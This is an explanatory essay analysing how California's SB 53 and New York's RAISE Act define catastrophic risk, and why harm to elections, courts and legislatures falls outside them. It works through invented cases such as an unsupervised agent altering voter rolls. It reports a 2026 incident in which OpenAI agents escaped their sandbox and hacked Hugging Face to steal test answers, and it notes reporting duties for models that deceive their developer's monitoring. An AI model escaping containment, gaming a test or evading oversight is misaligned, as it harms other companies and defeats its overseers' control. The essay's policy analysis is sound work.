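# AI harm to elections, courts and legislatures under catastrophic-risk laws

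## The two laws and the public institutions in question

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are state laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both require the largest AI developers to assess, manage and report on "catastrophic risk". They define this, in outline, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. AI can seriously harm an election, a court or a legislature without killing or injuring anyone or damaging property.

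Suppose someone tells an AI agent, two days before a close mayoral election, to text 40,000 voters in neighborhoods that favor one candidate. Each message includes the voter's name and usual polling place, and a false notice that the polling place has moved. Three thousand people go to the wrong building and give up, and their candidate loses by 400 votes. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Even if one of the most powerful models wrote and sent every message, neither law would require its developer to check beforehand whether the model could do this, or to tell the state afterwards. The developer would have to report it if the same model, without supervision, carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property.

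### Whom the laws bind

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, share most of their definitions word for word. Both define a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, unlike a program built for one job such as reading X-rays. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

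Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers targeted. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges there.

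These provisions impose no duties on people who use the models or on developers of smaller models, although a smaller model could easily write a false notice about a polling place. California's legislators recognized a related problem, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

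### What developers must do

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models.

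The company largely chooses what its framework says. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes, described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Once a company has published a framework, though, failing to follow it is a violation. A company could add a promise about elections to the same document, but it is doubtful that a state could enforce that promise under these laws, since both define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

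The second duty is to publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they have arranged another schedule. Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California also protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers or violations.

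Then there are incident reports. A "critical safety incident" is an event that a frontier developer must report to the state, and the category is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of control or a breach of the model's weights that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The two states differ mainly in timing and enforcement:

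| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026, for most duties | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
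| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| State's first annual report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 |

New York also requires a large frontier developer to register by filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners, to renew the statement every two years, and to pay a share of the new office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

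In both states the attorney general brings the civil action for the larger penalties, which only large frontier developers face. The penalties apply to failing to disclose or report, making false statements and breaking commitments. A company whose model contributed to 60 deaths would owe nothing under these provisions if it had published its documents, followed its framework and reported on time. It might still be liable under other laws, since both statutes leave those duties intact. Under the present design, adding elections or courts to the definition of catastrophic risk would create duties to assess, disclose and report, but would not by itself make a developer liable for harm to an election.

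The reporting threshold has already excluded one prominent incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it as one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models autonomously attacking another company. The agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

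Both laws list unsupervised cyberattacks, so this one presumably fell outside them because the harm was too small. Hugging Face is a private company, so the case is not direct evidence about public institutions, but it shows state officials applying the threshold as written, even to an event that alarmed them enough to hold a hearing. The state had other ways to respond. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit in November over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

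### How the laws came about

SB 53 follows an earlier, broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

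Most of the legislature's changes to the new bill weakened it further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The summary also describes an earlier version that concerned risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final text lowered the first figure to 50, which broadened the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener argued that the governor should have chosen the original bill, according to Pho (2026),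 in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes, which lawmakers passed as an amendment the following year. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It repealed the original article and replaced it with a text much closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, identifies the 72-hour deadline as one of the remaining differences.

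Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, highlighted its requirement for a yearly independent audit, which starts in 2028 and has no counterpart in the other two states. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

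### Whether federal law has overridden them

Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that overrides it, and SB 53 expressly gives way where that happens, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not done so. The federal moves so far have come from the executive branch. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists them: a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. Pressure can have an effect even without a statute. Colorado replaced its own AI law with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

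The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in effect.

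That choice would affect any state that wanted to add institutional harm to its law. A floor would probably allow the addition. The July wording might forbid it, unless a court decided that harm to an election falls outside "catastrophic risk" and therefore outside the clause. The bill would not fill the gap itself, because its own definition uses nearly the same casualty and dollar thresholds.

The state laws also differ in how easily they could change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list omits "catastrophic risk", so the yearly review addresses which developers the law binds but not which harms it covers. New York's office may recommend any update to the act in its annual reports, and it can write rules to carry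 out the existing act.

### What elections, courts and legislatures are for

For an election to work, officials must correctly identify who may vote, voters must know when, where and how to vote, and officials must count the ballots and certify (formally declare) the result by a legal deadline. The false text messages in the mayoral race interfere with voters' knowledge of how to take part but don't affect the count.

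Courts decide disputes between particular parties by applying law to facts. American judges usually rely on the documents, recordings and witnesses that the parties bring rather than investigating themselves, which is why so much procedure concerns whether evidence is authentic. If nobody catches a forged recording, a court can follow every rule and still reach a wrong judgment. Courts also have to decide within a useful time, with a limited number of judges and clerks.

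Legislators make law on behalf of their constituents, the people they represent. They learn little from elections about what constituents want on a given bill, so they rely on letters, calls, meetings and testimony. Ten thousand letters from invented constituents would mislead a member who took them as real, and could also keep the member from noticing letters from real constituents.

Elections, courts and legislatures take in votes, evidence and opinion from the public and turn them into binding decisions. An AI system can falsify these inputs or produce more of them than staff can handle.

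Three different harms can follow. *Election interference* is improper action that affects who can vote, what voters are told, or how votes are counted and certified. *Institutional dysfunction* is a public body's failure to perform a function the law assigns to it, not merely a decision that someone dislikes. *Loss of public trust* is a decline in people's belief that an institution does its job properly, whether or not that belief was warranted.

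These harms often occur together, but they need not. In the mayoral race, the false messages are election interference even if the city counts and certifies every ballot on time, nobody ever discovers the scheme, and confidence in the vote stays high. A court that receives so many machine-written filings that it cannot hear cases within the time the law allows is dysfunctional, even if no election is involved. A false story about rigged voting machines, spread after the polls close, could destroy trust in an accurate count.

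In the legislative findings of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "public trust" means trust in AI technologies, which legislators hoped greater transparency would improve. California's legislature singled out the dangers of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings.

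## What counts as a catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The California Legislature's SB 53 and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment that gave the RAISE Act its present form, use the same wording to define catastrophic risk. The definition is one long sentence followed by a list of exclusions. A risk counts only if it satisfies every clause and falls under none of the exclusions. Any of several clauses can exclude harm to a public institution, and what a legislature would have to change to cover that harm depends on which clause excludes it.

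### What the definition requires

The sentence begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer must assess the risk before any harm occurs. But the risk must be of the deaths, injuries or property losses listed later in the sentence, so a developer that foresees only misled voters has no catastrophic risk to assess. Neither legislature defined "foreseeable" or "material".

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm, which roughly means playing a real part in causing it. Deployment includes giving outsiders a model to use, copy or combine with other software, so the definition can cover harm that a customer causes.

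The casualty-and-dollar test requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries apparently count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage would not meet the test. Property may be "tangible or intangible", which presumably includes data as well as buildings. A separate section of each law excludes any fall in the value of equity, so if a model caused a stock market crash, the fall in share prices would not count toward the $1 billion.

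Some law-firm pages from late 2025 give an outdated casualty figure for New York. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists "100+ deaths" for New York and "50+ deaths" for California. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 used 100, but the March 2026 amendment replaced it with "more than fifty people". The firm's later summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has the current number.

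The harm must also arise "from a single incident". Grammatically, those words could apply only to the property damage mentioned just before them, in which case casualties could be added up over many events. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read them as covering both kinds of harm, and a court would probably agree. Neither law defines "incident", so it is unclear whether a month of connected attacks by one agent would be one incident or dozens. Lawmakers could have used the clearer wording in a June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, which covered cyberattacks "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

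During that incident, the model must do at least one of three things, the listed conduct:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

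Only the second item requires that no human be supervising the model. A cyberattack in which a person directs a model step by step therefore falls outside that item, however large the damage. The third item lists no crimes, so anything a model does after evading control can count if the harm is severe enough.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exclusions for public information, federal activity and equity were among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns.

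### Six test cases

The following incidents are invented. In each, assume that the model is a frontier model from a large frontier developer.

1. **The wrong date.** The day before a state election, a campaign worker uses a model to clone the voice of the state's chief election official and telephones 200,000 voters. The voice tells them that voting has moved to Wednesday. Thousands stay home on Tuesday.
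2. **The altered roll.** A political consultant tells an AI agent to help a candidate win and leaves it running for a week. Nobody supervises it. The agent breaks into a county's registration database and marks 30,000 eligible voters as having moved away. Many cannot cast an ordinary ballot.
3. **The clogged court.** Over three months, people without lawyers use AI to write 9,000 motions for one county court. Many cite cases that do not exist. Judges and clerks have to check each one, and the court misses legal deadlines for hearing other people's cases.
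4. **The invented constituents.** A lobbying firm uses a model to write 12,000 letters from people who do not exist. Three legislators change their minds, and a bill fails by two votes.
5. **The slow decline.** Over four years, many people use many models to produce false stories about vote counting. The share of residents who trust the state's results falls from 70 to 45 percent, although the counts are accurate. No single story or day accounts for the fall.
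6. **The riot.** A man has a model make a video that appears to show election workers shredding ballots. A crowd storms the counting center, and 60 people suffer serious injuries.

The table shows whether each case meets each clause. Strictly, the first two columns should cover deaths, injuries and property loss, but most of the cases would fail at that point. Those columns instead cover the harm described in each case, to show how the other clauses apply.

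| Case | Foreseeable and material | Material contribution | Casualty-and-dollar test | Single incident | Listed conduct | Clear of exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong date | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Altered roll | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Clogged court | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4. Invented constituents | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably | No | Yes |
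| 5. Slow decline | Arguable | Unclear | No | No | No | Only in part |
| 6. Riot | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the six is a catastrophic risk. The altered roll comes closest in the type of conduct, because an unsupervised break-in to a government database is a cyberattack, but the harm is too small. Nobody is hurt, and although the registration data may well be intangible property, restoring 30,000 records from a backup would cost far less than $1 billion.

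The riot caused enough injuries to qualify, with 60 serious ones in one afternoon, but it fails the conduct clause because a person requested the video and decided to publish it, and making a false video is not on the list. Even if an unsupervised agent had made and posted the video itself, its conduct would probably fall outside the second item, since the crowd committed the assaults. If the agent had first evaded its user's control, however, the riot would satisfy the conduct clause, and a developer that could foresee such an event would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk. The laws can therefore cover harm that starts with an election, but only when it includes injuries or property loss.

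The wrong-date case would also fall outside the conduct clause, even if no human had supervised the AI, because deceiving voters is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. Theft by false pretense means tricking someone out of property, and a lost chance to vote is hard to describe as property. The invented-constituents case fails for the same reason, since the lobbyists used deception to obtain a legislative vote rather than money. Extortion is the only crime on the list that directly protects official decisions. California's Penal Code defines it to include using force or fear to obtain an official act from a public officer. If an unsupervised agent had threatened the three legislators instead, the conduct clause might therefore apply, but the severity test would still exclude the case.

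The clogged court and the slow decline in trust also appear to fail the "single incident" requirement. The 9,000 motions come from separate people with separate disputes, nobody needs to have planned the result, and the harm is serious only when the motions are added together. The decline in trust is even harder to fit, since it has no beginning that a developer could report. Some of the decline might also fall under the public-information exclusion, if the models were mostly restating false stories already on the web.

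### Is a repeated election a loss of property?

Suppose a judge orders a new election because the roll was altered. The public then pays for polling places, ballots and staff a second time. If that expense counts as "damage to, or loss of, property", election interference could meet the severity test even if no one is injured.

There is a reasonable case that it does, because money is property and a county that has to pay twice has lost some of it. The definition expressly includes intangible property and excludes lost equity value. That exclusion suggests that legislators expected the word "property" to cover some purely financial losses. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, while New York's act has no matching instruction.

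The case against is somewhat stronger. Damage and loss ordinarily happen to something a person already owns, such as a building, a database or a bank balance that a thief empties. A county that reruns an election spends its budget on a service, and lawyers usually treat that expense as a financial consequence of harm, separate from damage to property. The drafting history also supports this reading. The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the final wording in one place, but elsewhere describes the test as damage to "rights in money or property". That broader phrase probably survives from an earlier draft. If so, the legislature replaced it with narrower wording.

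The question matters less than it seems because, even on the generous reading, public spending alone would almost never reach the $1 billion threshold. California's 2021 recall election for governor, a statewide vote outside the normal calendar, cost about $200 million, or roughly $9 for each of its 22 million registered voters. At that rate, an election would need about 110 million registered voters to cost $1 billion. Romania, which repeated its presidential election in 2025 after a court annulled the first attempt, has about 18 million, so it would have had to spend more than $55 per voter to reach the threshold, six times California's rate. A new election in one county would cost a tiny fraction of that amount. A legislature that wanted to cover such cases would therefore have to do more than clarify the word "property".

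### Broader wording that legislators gave up

Earlier bills used the term "critical harm" and defined it more broadly. The table compares three texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024); the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); and the definition now in both laws.

| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
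|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Crimes that count when a model acts largely alone | Any in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, for New York's Penal Law | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
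| Clause for other harms of similar severity | Yes | No | No |

New York's first version would have made the argument about rerun elections easier. The money a county must spend to hold an election again fits much more naturally under "rights in money" than under property damage. With no single-incident limit, the costs of several connected attacks could have counted together, though the total would still have had to reach $1 billion.

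The New York bill's crime clause was broad but may have missed most crimes against elections. It covered crimes "specified in the penal law". In New York, the Penal Law is a specific body of statutes, and the state's main election offenses are in Article 17 of the Election Law instead. An unsupervised agent that tampered with a voter roll would probably still have qualified, because the Penal Law includes computer-tampering offenses. An agent that only told people the wrong election date might not have. SB 1047 had a similar weakness because it referred to California's Penal Code, while most of the state's election offenses are in its Elections Code. Anyone reusing this wording to protect elections would need to name the election statutes as well.

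Both earlier bills also counted a model's "solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime. In the riot, an unsupervised agent that made the video and urged the crowd to attack might have been soliciting assault, but the test under the present laws is whether the model's own conduct would be assault.

SB 1047's last clause was the broadest, adding to the specific harms any "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. On one reading, this covered a stolen statewide election, because the clause had to include something the earlier ones did not, and it set no minimum for deaths or financial damage. Altering a whole state's voter rolls on behalf of a foreign government could plausibly be a grave harm to public security.

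But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and those in SB 1047 all involved mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A delayed court calendar or a defeated bill also doesn't fit naturally under "public safety and security." The clause might have covered an extreme version of the altered roll, but probably not the clogged court, the invented constituents or the slow decline.

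That uncertainty itself drew objections. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader expected courts to apply the text as written, while another replied that such a phrase could "easily be interpreted" to cover more. A company deciding what to test would face the same disagreement without a judge to settle it, though internet comments are not evidence of what a court would do.

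Governor Hochul made a related complaint about New York's first version, which had no such catch-all. According to DWT, her signing memorandum said that version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, reported that she had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. Legislators at first resisted weakening the bill that much and won some changes, but California's definition of catastrophic risk stayed in.

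### Why incident reports do not fill the gap

The present laws mostly prevent states from learning about election interference through incident reports, because every kind of critical safety incident depends either on the definition of catastrophic risk or on physical injury. A law could require reports of such interference even if developers had no duty to test for it in advance.

The reporting duty can begin far below 51 casualties, because a single injury is enough if it results from a loss of control, or from unauthorized access to a model's weights or their alteration or theft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, simplified the duty to incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which makes it sound broader than it is.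 The riot injures 60 people, but nobody stole the model or lost control of it, so its developer would have nothing to report.

A developer must report a model's use of deceptive techniques to defeat the developer's own controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lying to voters, judges or legislators does not count. In the example of the altered voter roll, if the agent hid the break-in from the developer's monitoring and so showed that it could carry out far more destructive cyberattacks unnoticed, the developer might have to report the incident, but only because of that deception.

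Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, so a county clerk could report the altered roll to the state. But the form must have a place to explain why the event qualifies, and the clerk would have no good explanation. California's Office of Emergency Services may review public reports but does not have to. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

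SB 1047 would have required reports earlier, even if no one had been injured. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener, the bill's author, told Mission Local he believed this would have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and he may well be right. An election incident would still have raised the same question, though, because the increased risk had to be a risk of critical harm.

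Either state could widen its reporting requirements. New York's new office may consider extra requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. It might try to use that power to ask about attacks on public institutions, although a developer could object that the act's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk as the act defines it. In California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations in November for new law that would widen incident reporting, impose mandatory safety standards and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. Its reasons concern models escaping test environments and AI that develops its own successors.

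### Why legislators chose a narrow test

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out propaganda, election deepfakes and large-scale manipulation by bots, although legislators considered these risks. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the risks of frontier models, it discussed propaganda first, before cyberattacks and biological weapons. It noted that people had already used deepfakes to try to influence elections, and warned that large-scale manipulation by bots "could undermine democratic institutions".

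The expert group whose report shaped SB 53 advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee did not say why it left out elections, but it argued that each kind of conduct it listed once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply. By that standard, much election deception looks old. People were telephoning voters with the wrong date and writing to legislators under false names long before language models existed. AI makes such deception cheaper and more convincing, but it does not obviously add a new capability.

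A test based on numbers is also easier to follow. A company can ask its engineers whether a model could help someone kill 51 people, and two people who disagree about politics can agree on the number of dead. They are more likely to disagree about whether a misleading message "damaged" an election, particularly if the state official deciding the question belongs to one of the parties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations already complained that SB 53's whistleblower provision used "inherently subjective" terms, and they would have had a much stronger complaint about a clause on harm to democracy.

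These are good reasons for a specific test, but they don't justify measuring severity only in casualties and property. The altered roll resulted from an unsupervised cyberattack, which is already on the list, so legislators have accepted that it is a new and serious capability. The case fails the test only because the damage falls on voters. Marginal risk helps to explain which kinds of conduct belong in the definition, but it is no reason to ignore 30,000 people who could not vote normally. Those voters can be counted, as can a court's missed deadlines, and both numbers are probably easier to establish than whether a risk was "foreseeable" or an injury "serious", terms that the laws already use without defining.

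The purpose of SB 53 strengthens this reply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt bad rules and those that wait may act too late. According to the guide, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks. A definition that leaves out institutions produces almost no evidence about risks to them. If legislators omitted elections because the danger was unproven, the omission makes developers less likely to produce the evidence needed to prove it.

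The reply is much weaker for other cases. Counting the legislators who would have voted differently without the invented letters would be harder than counting the voters missing from a roll. In the slow decline, the only number is a survey result, which could fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

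## What it means for an institution to stop working

Before officials count the voters missing from a roll or the deadlines a court has missed, legislators would have to decide what those numbers are evidence of. They could treat them as evidence of institutional dysfunction, which is a public body's failure to perform a function that the law assigns to it. A function here means a task specific enough for an outsider to check, such as hearing eviction cases within the time the law allows, and not a general aim such as doing justice.

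This definition excludes much of what people call failure. A court that misreads a statute or a legislature that passes a foolish law has still made a decision, which can be corrected by appeal or repeal. An institution becomes dysfunctional when it makes more errors than the available means can correct. An unpopular election result is not a sign of dysfunction if officials ran the vote and the count as the law requires.

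Slow service is harder to distinguish from a failure to function. A court that takes six months over cases it used to finish in four is doing its job less well. It stops doing its job when it misses a legal deadline or, where there is no deadline, when its decisions come too late to be of use, such as a ruling on who may vote that arrives after the election. Deliberate reform can also end an institution's function. If a legislature closes a county court and sends its cases to the next county, the old court stops hearing cases, but only because the legislature had the legal authority to move them.

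### Harm to society as well as to individuals

In the clogged-court case, the tenants and creditors whose hearings are delayed are plainly worse off, but it is less obvious that anyone else is. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, provides useful terms for describing the rest of the damage. She defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, then asks whose interest it is.

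Her first example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of color whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across everyone the system discriminates against. Societal harm is a setback to the interest that everyone, including people the cameras never scan, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Her other examples concern public institutions directly. When a company uses personal data to manipulate voters, the people it profiles may have consented to the use of their data, but other people never consented to a manipulated election. When officials rely on an AI system to allocate benefits or detect tax fraud, a person wrongly denied benefits may be able to appeal. But if the officials cannot check or explain what the system does, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions, which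 weakens the rule of law even for people who never applied.

Adding up individual injuries can miss some of the harm, as a variation on the last example shows. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and, by luck, all of them are correct. Nobody is injured, so the sum is zero, yet officials have used state power 1,000 times without being able to justify it. A skeptic could answer that each resident has a personal interest in accountable government, so the societal harm is still a sum of many tiny parts. That may be philosophically right, but it makes little practical difference because hardly anyone would go to court over so small a share.

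Smuha gives further reasons why individual lawsuits miss societal harm. People often do not know that an AI system affected them, and some accepted the practice in return for a personal benefit. Societal harm tends to appear late and to build up from repeated acts by many people and organizations, none of which caused it alone. The casualty-and-dollar test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act adds up injuries and property losses, so in her terms it measures individual and collective harm but not societal harm.

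She models her remedy on environmental law, which does not depend on injured individuals to enforce it. European law requires impact assessments before projects that could do significant environmental damage, provides for a public agency to monitor the environment, and lets people challenge some decisions without proving a personal injury. She concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that existing indexes break the rule of law into elements that researchers can assess country by country.

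In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) reach a similar position from the study of financial crises. When one bank's failure brings down others, the breakdown of the system is a different loss from depositors' combined losses. They count AI systems embedded in government and law enforcement among the possible sources of such a breakdown. They use "collective harm" for harm that exceeds the sum of individual effects, which Smuha calls "societal harm".

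### Can AI damage an institution by working as intended?

In all six test cases, somebody uses AI to deceive or attack, or the AI makes mistakes. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI wears institutions down even when people use it as its makers intended.

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as law or medicine, rather than a particular court or hospital. People in such a field learn from one another, follow rules whose reasons they understand, and change the rules slowly as circumstances change. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens the expertise, decision-making and human relationships that all this depends on.

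Relying on AI can erode an institution's expertise. A junior lawyer who has a model research a question does not learn what doing the research would have taught. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution is harmed whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A right answer lets the lawyer's skills fade and gives employers less reason to pay for them, while a wrong one leaves somebody to find and fix the mistake. Their evidence includes a survey in which office workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. The survey gives their conclusion some support, but people can put less effort into particular tasks without a whole profession losing its skills.

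They also argue that AI can only draw on the past and rarely has original ideas. That is no longer true of the best models, but the premise does not depend on it, because a more capable model gives people even more reason to hand over their work. One of their footnotes supports a more hopeful view. When legal database companies offered law schools discounts for training students on their products, some schools responded by building free public databases of law.

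When an institution uses an AI system to make decisions, it relies on moral choices that the system's developers made and its users may never see. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who gives a defendant a far longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended because her AI system calculated it in a way nobody can explain. The defendant cannot contest the reasoning, and colleagues who might have objected to a bad rule do not know it exists.

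Better design could fix part of this. Hartzog and Silbey quote a proposal by the researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to keep people clearly accountable, let staff verify that the system works, and keep AI out of tasks where it would undermine an agency's legitimacy. They reply that pressure to save time and money will erode such safeguards. This prediction about managers is plausible, but a well-run court system could prove it wrong.

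Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether the output of an AI that reasoned perfectly should count as law in the full sense. No safeguard would fix this part of the problem. People who believe that a defendant has a right to a human judge will say no. Those who think the right is to good reasons and an appeal may say yes, and for them Hartzog and Silbey's premise describes badly designed systems rather than AI in general.

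The last premise is that AI isolates people by replacing conversations with colleagues and neighbors, and that its flattery makes ordinary disagreement harder to tolerate. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", meaning AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54 percent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 percent as less trustworthy. The study did not measure effects on courts or legislatures.

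In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Paul Horwitz called isolation probably the "most indisputable" of the charges. It is also the furthest from any function the law assigns, since judges who hardly speak to one another can still hear cases on time. Much of the isolation also came before AI, which Horwitz compares to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. Hartzog and Silbey rely on Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, which dates Americans' withdrawal from community life to the last third of the twentieth century.

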